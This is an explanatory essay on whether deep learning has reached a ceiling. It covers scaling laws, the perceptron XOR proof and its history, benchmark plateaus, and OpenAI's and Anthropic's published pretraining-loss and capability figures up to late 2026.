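# Has AI progress hit a ceiling? Telling architectural limits from fundamental ones

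## What a ceiling is, and four kinds of limit

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), a ceiling is a level of ability that a given approach cannot pass, however much more anyone spends on it. That approach is nearly always deep learning, which means training large neural networks on examples, and which took over the field after 2012. People have been predicting its ceiling for almost as long. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) traced nearly every recent advance back to one technique from 1986 and asked whether researchers had already got most of what they could out of it, in which case progress might plateau. At the time, a program that wrote captions for photographs could describe a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Developers still train with the 1986 technique, but the plateau did not arrive. In July 2025, models from Google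 DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People still argue about a ceiling, and much of the argument depends on what exactly they expect to stop, and why.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation laid out in layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's value affects the other's. MIT Technology Review uses the example of a network that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Ten thousand neurons in the bottom layer each hold the brightness of one pixel, the values pass up through several layers, and two neurons at the top stand for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless.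 Training improves them without anyone writing rules about hot dogs. It compares each answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers to find how much every connection contributed to the error, using the 1986 technique called backpropagation. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating that step millions of times is called gradient descent.

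Language models do the same with text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens. The common words and the full stop are one token each, and "Leiden" is split into "Lei" and "den". Using only whole words would require an enormous vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle new words, while using single letters would make every text very long.

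Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, updates each list with information from the other tokens, a step called attention. For every token, the network scores how relevant each of the others is, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in the others' numbers in those proportions. As a result, "bank" has different numbers near "river" than near "withdraw some money". In a model that writes text, each token gets information only from the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next.

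In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This needs no human labels, because the text contains the right answers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI make use of what pretraining produces.

The loss measures a model's error in pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.10 after "I really like". The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30. Their average, 2.30, is the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss is also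 called log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is 10, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers report the pretraining loss on text the model has not seen. Scores from different model families cannot be compared directly, because they depend on the data and on how each developer splits text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

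A second stage, reinforcement learning, follows pretraining, and pretraining loss does not measure it. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during this stage. On checkable tasks, the model makes attempts at a problem, a program checks whether the code runs or the answer is correct, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This method generates its own training data and exploits the fact that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. The argument that a language model can only imitate its training text describes pretraining but leaves out this second stage.

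Training of this kind also improves the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while a model with a chain of thought compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Generating the extra text takes computing power each time someone uses the model. By the start of 2026, developers were getting more of their gains from such methods than from making models bigger.

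### What more computing power buys

Researchers noticed that loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more on pretraining. A formula for that regularity is a scaling law, and its simplest version is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used for training, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. A sets the size of the loss above that floor, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as C grows. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits this form to the lowest loss reached at each level of computing power, so the formula assumes that the developer divides computing power well between a larger model and more text.

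For a set of round numbers, let E be 1.7, let the removable part start at 1.0, and let α be 0.15.

| Computing power | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10× | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 100× | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,000× | 0.35 | 2.05 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss. The first increase lowers the total loss by 0.29, the second by 0.21 and the third by 0.15. Halving the removable loss takes about a hundred times as much computing power.

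These round numbers are close to measured ones. The floor term comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that introduced the model Chinchilla. Its fuller formula has separate terms for model size and amount of text, with exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28, and a floor of about 1.69. When a developer splits the computing budget optimally between the two, the exponents combine into a single exponent for computing power of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

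Both sides of the ceiling debate can cite this curve, because it shows diminishing returns but no point at which improvement stops. It is also less reliable than it looks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slopes differ between experimental settings, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse the further it is extended beyond the runs used to fit it. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not tell us what a model can do at that loss. Thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

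### Three claims about a ceiling

People who say that AI has hit a ceiling may mean that progress has stopped, that the present approach will fall short of human ability, or that no machine learning could ever reach it. These claims need different evidence, but people often conflate them. In his 2017 MIT Technology Review article, James Somers doubted that deep learning could ever add up to something as powerful as the human mind, and within a few lines asked whether progress was about to level off.

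Measurements can refute the claim that progress has stopped. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Progress could still stop, and the four scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from stagnation to acceleration. But a halt would not by itself reveal its cause, which might be that investors had run out of money.

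Fast progress is only weak evidence against the claim that the present approach will stop short of human ability, because progress can stay fast right up to the point where it stops. Anyone who makes this claim needs to name something people can do and explain why the approach can't produce it, however much is spent on it. They also need to define the approach. If it means only pretraining on text, developers have already moved beyond it. If it means any transformer that gradient descent can train, on any task, the claim is much bolder.

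The claim that no machine learning system could reach human-level intelligence covers designs that nobody has invented yet, so failures in current products cannot establish it. It needs something like a proof. Because people also learn from experience, an argument that rules out every learner rules out people too, unless it names a relevant difference between them and machines.

### Two senses of "local maximum"

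Critics also say that deep learning is a local maximum, meaning that no small change would improve it even though a better approach exists. Researchers who pursue only incremental improvements would get stuck there.

The phrase has a technical use in the training of a single model. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it can settle where no small step helps, even though a very different set of weights would do better. (Textbooks usually call this a local minimum, because training pushes the loss down.) Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning. A system that always repeats the actions that have earned rewards so far will explore only a small part of its environment and finish with a strategy that is only locally optimal. The usual fix is to make it try random actions as well. This problem probably does little to hold back large-scale pretraining,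 because larger runs keep reaching lower losses along a fairly smooth curve, which would be surprising if training regularly got stuck at poor solutions.

The dispute over a ceiling is about how the field searches for methods. Researchers adjust an existing design, keep what scores better, and repeat. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper on backpropagation, complained to MIT Technology Review that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations" when people should have been asking what was really deficient in their methods. This kind of search can miss a method that performs badly for years but would eventually outperform the others. Backpropagation was such a method, and it took 26 years for computers to become fast enough to show its worth. If deep learning is a local maximum in this sense, AI as a whole need not have a ceiling, but getting past the present one starts with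 work on methods that initially seem worse.

### Four kinds of limit

A model's failure at a task may come from any of four kinds of limit, which differ in what would remove them. Telling them apart in a real case takes some care.

A resource limit is one that more computing power, data or money would lift without a change in design or training method. For example, a model small enough to run on a phone gets more facts wrong than a larger model with the same design and kind of training. The scarce resource is not always obvious. In 2022, when developers were building ever larger models, the Chinchilla team calculated that DeepMind's model Gopher should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget, and it beat Gopher.

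A training limit comes from the data a model is trained on or the task it is trained to do, and different training would lift it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Most training data comes from Western sources. Adding text from and about Ethiopia would address the gap directly, whereas adding more text in the same proportions would close it slowly and wastefully.

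An architectural limit comes from how the model is built, and a different design would remove it. Translation software once relied on networks that compressed the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers of fixed length, then wrote the translation from that list. These networks translated short sentences well, but quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer, because the list could not hold everything in them. Attention, first introduced to fix this problem, let the network draw on every word of the source as it wrote, and quality on long sentences held up.

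A fundamental limit holds for every learner or computer that meets stated assumptions, whatever its design. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word may rank "chocolate" first after "I really like", but the sender may be about to type "cheese", and the words so far don't determine which. The floor E in the scaling law stands for this remaining uncertainty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies E with the loss of the best possible predictor, which doesn't change with more weights or training text.

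The floor depends on the stated assumptions about what information the predictor has. A keyboard with access to the sender's shopping list would have a lower one. A measured floor may also include more than the uncertainty of the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of formula to diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and found a higher E. The text is no less predictable for a diffusion model, so part of the higher figure must come from the model's design or from the way its loss is calculated.

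The most damaging mistake of this sort in the history of neural networks came from misreading a correct proof. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* that networks with only an input layer and an output layer could perform only the most basic functions. Most researchers concluded that all neural networks had this limit and gave up on them, though the proof covered only the two-layer design. Networks with more layers could in theory do far more, but nobody knew how to train them until backpropagation provided a method in 1986. Even then they achieved little because they lacked computing power, and a deep network trained this way did not beat the best existing image-recognition systems until 2012.

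## How to tell which kind of limit a failure shows

Researchers misread the 1969 proof about neural networks, and five questions help to avoid the same mistake with a failure in a current system:

1. If someone has proved the limit, which models and conditions does the proof cover?
2. Does the failure go away when researchers change one component and keep the data and computing power the same?
3. As models grow, does the error keep falling slowly, or does it level off?
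4. Do people, or other kinds of machine, fail in the same way?
5. If there is a workaround, how fast does its cost grow?

None of these settles a case alone. The perceptron, the early neural network the proof was about, is a good case to try them on because nobody now disputes how it turned out.

### What a proof covers

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, describe a perceptron as a machine that makes yes-or-no decisions using a set of simple features. Each feature checks some part of the input and has a weight. The machine adds up the weights of the features it finds and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the features.

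The smallest task it cannot do is exclusive-or (XOR), where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. If each feature checks a single input, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, each of the four possible cases sets a condition on these values.

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

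Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output is enough to solve the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives a network in which this hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on. A weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5 will achieve this. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

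| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

The theorem still stands. It just doesn't cover this network.

The XOR limit doesn't apply to every perceptron, since a feature that checked both inputs at once could detect XOR directly. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this: "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." Their main restriction was on a perceptron's order, the largest number of inputs that any one feature may check. XOR needs order 2. The general version is parity, deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on, and it needs order n for n inputs.

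*Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) goes through the proof. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the parity, so averaging a working perceptron over all shuffles gives another working perceptron, whose total depends only on how many inputs are on. If no feature checks more than k inputs, that total is a polynomial of degree at most k. To give the right answers, it must cross the threshold n times as the count goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. The best-known perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I, had 400 inputs and features that each checked up to 40 of them, so it could not compute the parity of all its inputs.

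XOR can also be hidden in other problems. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't tell whether a figure is in one piece if each of its features depends on only a small patch of the picture. They drew a long figure in separate parts, where changing either end joins the parts and changing both ends separates them again. No feature covers both ends, so the two ends act like the two inputs of XOR.

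Other conditions in a proof matter as much as the choice of model. The XOR proof allows weights of any size and precision, so more precise hardware would not remove the limit, but a proof about numbers rounded to a few digits may not hold for a machine that keeps more digits. The number of passes also matters, and a perceptron processes the picture in only one. Liu describes another result from the same book, in which a small robot that moves around the picture, remembering only two positions, can work out whether the figure is in one piece. For the same reason, a proof about a single pass through a language model does not cover a model that writes out a long chain of thought. Some proofs about transformers also assume a conjecture about circuits, so their conclusions may not hold if the conjecture is false.

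A proof that a model fails on some inputs does not show how often those inputs occur or whether anyone needs the model to handle them.

### What Minsky and Papert said about deeper networks

Minsky and Papert proved very little about multilayer networks, and they knew that such networks could be powerful. Their closing chapter, which Liu quotes, points out that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units. Their doubts were about learning. A theorem guaranteed that a simple training rule would find the right weights for a single layer if any existed, but they saw no reason to expect the same of deeper networks. They called this an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence they described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem, and they then acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem.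 Researchers instead developed backpropagation, which has no such guarantee but works well in practice.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert's book treated the single-layer machine as the finished structure, when perceptron researchers had only ever treated it as a "temporary handhold". Papert (1988) admitted in *One AI or Many?* that there was some hostility behind the book, and a belief that neural networks were wasting money and effort. He also said that other AI researchers had seized on it as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do.

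In 1981, Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that the authors gave a different account in the 1988 edition, arguing that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results.

 

The historical record supports much of what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* quotes from Minsky and Papert. Olazaran found that two of the three main American groups had left neural networks before *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to signal processing, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but could not get large grants from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and died in 1971.

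Olazaran calls the book the last push. In his view, the mathematics did not justify extending conclusions about single-layer perceptrons to neural networks in general, and people did so because a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to written rules, was winning the money and prestige. Consistent with his account, AI research was growing while neural networks were out of favour. Membership of the main AI interest group in the United States almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* gives the book a larger role, saying that it helped dismantle Rosenblatt's legacy, and notes that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. The book probably sped up a decline that had other causes, then gave people a respectable reason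 not to reconsider neural networks.

### Changing one component at a time

Researchers can often locate a limit by experiment, even when nobody has a proof about it. They change one part of a system, keep the data and computing power fixed, and see whether the failure goes away. If it does, the unchanged parts were not enough to cause it on their own.

The network that solves XOR adds a hidden unit, but it also has more weights, which might be what helped. To test this, the single-layer network can be given extra weights too, for instance by feeding it five copies of each input. The five weights for each input act as a single weight equal to their sum, so the same four conditions apply and the network still fails. The hidden unit therefore made the difference, and the limit is architectural. Comparisons between large models need the same care, because a new design often comes with more parameters,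 newer data and better tuning.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. Someone who added a hidden layer in the 1960s but kept the old training rule would have seen little benefit and might have concluded that depth was useless. The design and the training method had to change together. Papert thought that a lack of computing power had not held back the small demonstrations of the 1980s, which could have run "in 1970 with ease".

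### A slow slope or a floor

Minsky and Papert reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems, got worse quickly as the problems got harder, and usually improved little with more size and running time. That seems to describe a floor on the error rate, as XOR has. The best single-layer network gets three of the four XOR cases right, so the error rate can't fall below 25% however long the network trains.

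On realistic tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model's error rate is approaching a floor or still declining slowly. Two invented formulas for the error rate illustrate this, with the rate in per cent and C as computing power relative to the smallest model. The first, 10 + 30·C^(−0.18), has the same form as the scaling law and a floor of 10%. The second, 39.2·C^(−0.11), has no floor.

| Computing power | Error with a floor | Error without a floor |
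|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| 10× | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| 100× | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| 1,000× | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| 1,000,000× | 12.5% | 8.6% |
| 1,000,000,000× | 10.7% | 4.0% |

Suppose developers have only trained models up to 1,000×. The curves are never more than 0.8 points apart in that range, and chance alone typically shifts a score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point, so developers can't tell from the scores which curve is right. Yet under one curve, models will always get at least a tenth of the questions wrong, while under the other, their errors eventually almost disappear.

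If there is no floor, each tenfold increase removes 22% of the error, whereas with a floor the share removed shrinks from 25% to 23% and then 19%. A much larger test could detect that trend, but only if one of the two formulas is roughly right. Even then, a change in the data or the training method partway along the curve could produce the same bend. If the test can't settle the question, someone has to pay for much bigger models.

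Even a clear floor doesn't show what causes it. The 25% floor for XOR comes from the single-layer design, and adding one hidden unit removes it. To find the cause of another floor, researchers have to go back to changing one component at a time and checking whether the floor moves.

### Why a capped score always flattens

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also produce a false plateau. Suppose a model improves steadily, with its ratio of right to wrong answers tripling every year.

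| Year | Right to wrong | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

On a chart of scores, progress seems to speed up, then slow down, then almost stop, even though the underlying improvement hasn't changed. In the last two years, the model's remaining errors still fall by about two thirds each year, but there are hardly any left.

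Tripling the ratio is only one way to define steady improvement. Other definitions would give different curves, but they would all flatten, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points, however much it improves. Scores can also level off below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%.

A plateau is stronger evidence of a limit when scores level off well below the maximum, stay there while developers spend far more on computing power, and also level off on harder tests of the same skill.

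### Whether people have the same limit

Block also replied to Minsky and Papert that people can't see parity either. Nobody can tell by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, only one of which is a single piece, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell which one by eye. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so Block thought a machine that failed where people fail was working as intended.

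This argument is right that a limit people also have can't by itself keep a machine below human intelligence, since people are intelligent despite it. But people can count the dots one by one, or follow a line with a finger, and ordinary computer programs solve both problems easily. The limit that people and perceptrons share is on what they can take in at a glance, so a shared failure doesn't show that a limit is fundamental.

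If people can do something a machine can't, the limit can't apply to every learner, but that doesn't show what the machine lacks. Minsky and Papert considered the objection that people are universal learning machines, and replied that people start with highly structured brains, grow up in a structured culture, and take years to become good learners. Any of these might explain the difference.

Comparisons with people are easy to use selectively. Olazaran noticed that neural network researchers cared little about resemblance to the brain when their machines worked, but brought it up when the machines failed.

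### The price of a workaround

Perceptrons can compute parity if they have enough features. For three inputs, the weights can be 1 for each input that is on, −2 for each pair that is on, and 4 if all three are on. The total is 1 with one input on, 2 − 2 = 0 with two, and 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 with three, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer.

Each extra input doubles the largest weight and roughly doubles the number of features, so twenty inputs need about a million features and a hundred need about 10³⁰. Training time also grows quickly. Liu shows that the perceptron's learning rule, starting from zero, takes at least 2ⁿ/n steps to learn the parity of n inputs. That is about 52,000 steps for twenty inputs, which a computer can manage, and about 10²⁸ for a hundred, which no computer will ever finish. More computing power would lift this limit in principle, but in practice it is as firm as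 an architectural one.

Minsky and Papert were ahead of their critics in considering learning time and scale. They complained that researchers cited the theorem that a perceptron would eventually learn without asking how long it would take, and they saw little use in experiments that ignored what would happen at a realistic size. In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of their book, Bottou (2017) considers it more interesting to ask what they thought neural network research lacked than whether they killed it.

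Even if one workaround takes a lot of resources, another may take fewer. A network with one hidden layer of only a hundred units can compute the parity of a hundred inputs. The first unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the units' values. If five inputs are on, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of inputs that are on is odd.

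Finding such weights by training is a separate problem. Papert pointed out that a network with a hidden layer needed 2,232 repetitions to learn XOR, which has only four cases, and warned that neural networks "scale very badly". He was right to ask how much computation training would take, but he was extrapolating from toy problems, and much larger networks later improved fairly smoothly as developers spent more on them.

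## Whether measured progress has flattened

Critics have announced the end of that smooth improvement several times. The best-known example is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Nautilus* in March 2022. Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He suspected that deep learning was already close to diminishing returns and doubted that better prediction scores would bring real comprehension.

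In late 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a longtime advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet data does not.

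If deep learning was close to diminishing returns in 2022, both loss and ability should have levelled off soon afterwards. The 2024 reports imply only that larger pretrained models bring smaller gains. Sutskever expected other methods to take over, such as having models reason for longer, so a flat loss with rising ability would fit his view. For years outsiders could not check whether loss had levelled off, because developers rarely published it.

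### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all of them on one fixed sample of its internal code, which it kept out of their training data. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for recent models, and about 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI's staff began solving long-open mathematical problems. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76. The numbers are this low because much of a program is predictable, including closing brackets and the names of variables that have already appeared.

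Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to 13 of the models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026, when the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. That is about seven times as fast, but the ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

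Even a rate of 0.022 a year overstates progress in the middle of the series. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a year after Marcus's essay, and then hardly moved. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Marcus was therefore wrong about 2022, but progress at OpenAI did stall later, and the reports of late 2024 described a real stall. Someone who had seen only this chart at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the company had reached a ceiling.

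### What OpenAI gained while its loss stood still

OpenAI's models became far more capable during those years. In a reply to Pachocki on 4 December 2026, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
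|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. This comparison is close to an experiment that changes one component at a time. The three models predict text almost equally well, so most of o3's improvement must have come after pretraining, which means that GPT-4o's limits were largely due to its training.

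Orion, released as GPT-4.5, was a much bigger model. The extra size lowered the loss by 0.028 compared with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5's capability score was ten points higher. Anthropic needed two updates to gain as much, going from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 133 and then 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all at nearly the same loss. But o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had already gained more than fifteen points without any improvement in loss. Increasing size improved capability, but it was poor value compared with reinforcement learning.

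The table also shows that loss can be a poor way to rank models whose later training differed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best score.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show what caused the break in 2026. The cause matters because each possible explanation implies something different about the next few years.

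The company may have had a backlog of improvements. Raschka writes that reinforcement learning and the software around the models got most of the attention in 2025 and 2026, while pretraining continued as dull but useful work. If researchers collected better methods for two years and then applied them all to new base models, the loss would fall steeply for a while, then at roughly its old pace.

Part of the fall in loss also only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI spent the first months of the new trend matching a bigger model from February 2025. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.12 in at most 21 months, or roughly 0.07 a year, which is about three times the old pace rather than seven times.

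Larger training runs are another candidate. How much larger they would need to be depends on the scaling law's floor, which nobody knows for this code. The Chinchilla study, which used different text and older models, implies that the loss above the floor shrinks with computing power with an exponent of 0.15. If that exponent holds here, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about six times the computing power with a floor of 0.3 and about 65 times with a floor of 0.6. A developer could plausibly make a run six times larger from one generation to the next, but a 65-fold increase within a year would be difficult.

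Larger training runs do not seem to be the main explanation for recent progress at Anthropic. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That threshold is about five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023.

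AI systems may also have sped up AI research. METR examined this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

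The timing also makes research by AI agents a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's break. A base model that appeared in February 2026 came out of research and training in 2025, when agents were much weaker researchers than they had become by that autumn. Their help could better explain why the fall continued than why it began.

Some of the break could be an artefact. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry about the shape of the curve. Thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss rises from, say, 0.90 to 0.95. A change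 of that size could have hidden real progress in the flat years after GPT-4, but it could not produce a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. More code in the training data could produce one, since the test consists entirely of code.

Anthropic's curve is some evidence against a pure artefact, because Anthropic measures its loss on different data. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The stall before 2026 therefore seems specific to OpenAI rather than general to pretraining. The last three models on Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026, are unreleased. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

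Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with computing power on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If old and new models lay on one curve, larger runs would be enough to explain the break. If the new models lay below it, that would mean OpenAI had found better methods or data.

### Capability indices

To find out whether ability has flattened, researchers need a measure that includes reinforcement learning and doesn't flatten by construction, as any single benchmark does near its maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. The statistics come from exam scoring. In an index of the same type for mathematics, the research group Epoch AI gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

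P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, the ratio of right to wrong answers is e^(θ − b). Tripling the ratio therefore adds 1.1 to θ, whether the score goes from 25% to 50% or from 96.4% to 98.8%. The method still relies on hard questions, because a perfect score gives only a lower limit on a model's ability.

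That formula comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's measure of task length, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning exercises. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early part of each series. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

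On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the study doesn't establish an exact rate. The speed-up still appeared when the researchers filled in values between record-setting releases, so it wasn't just the result of companies releasing models more often.

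WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted it best, meaning that models kept improving but no faster than before. Each model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks recent reinforcement learning has not targeted those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in pace. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly than scores on the other three measures. Those measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have trained their models intensively.

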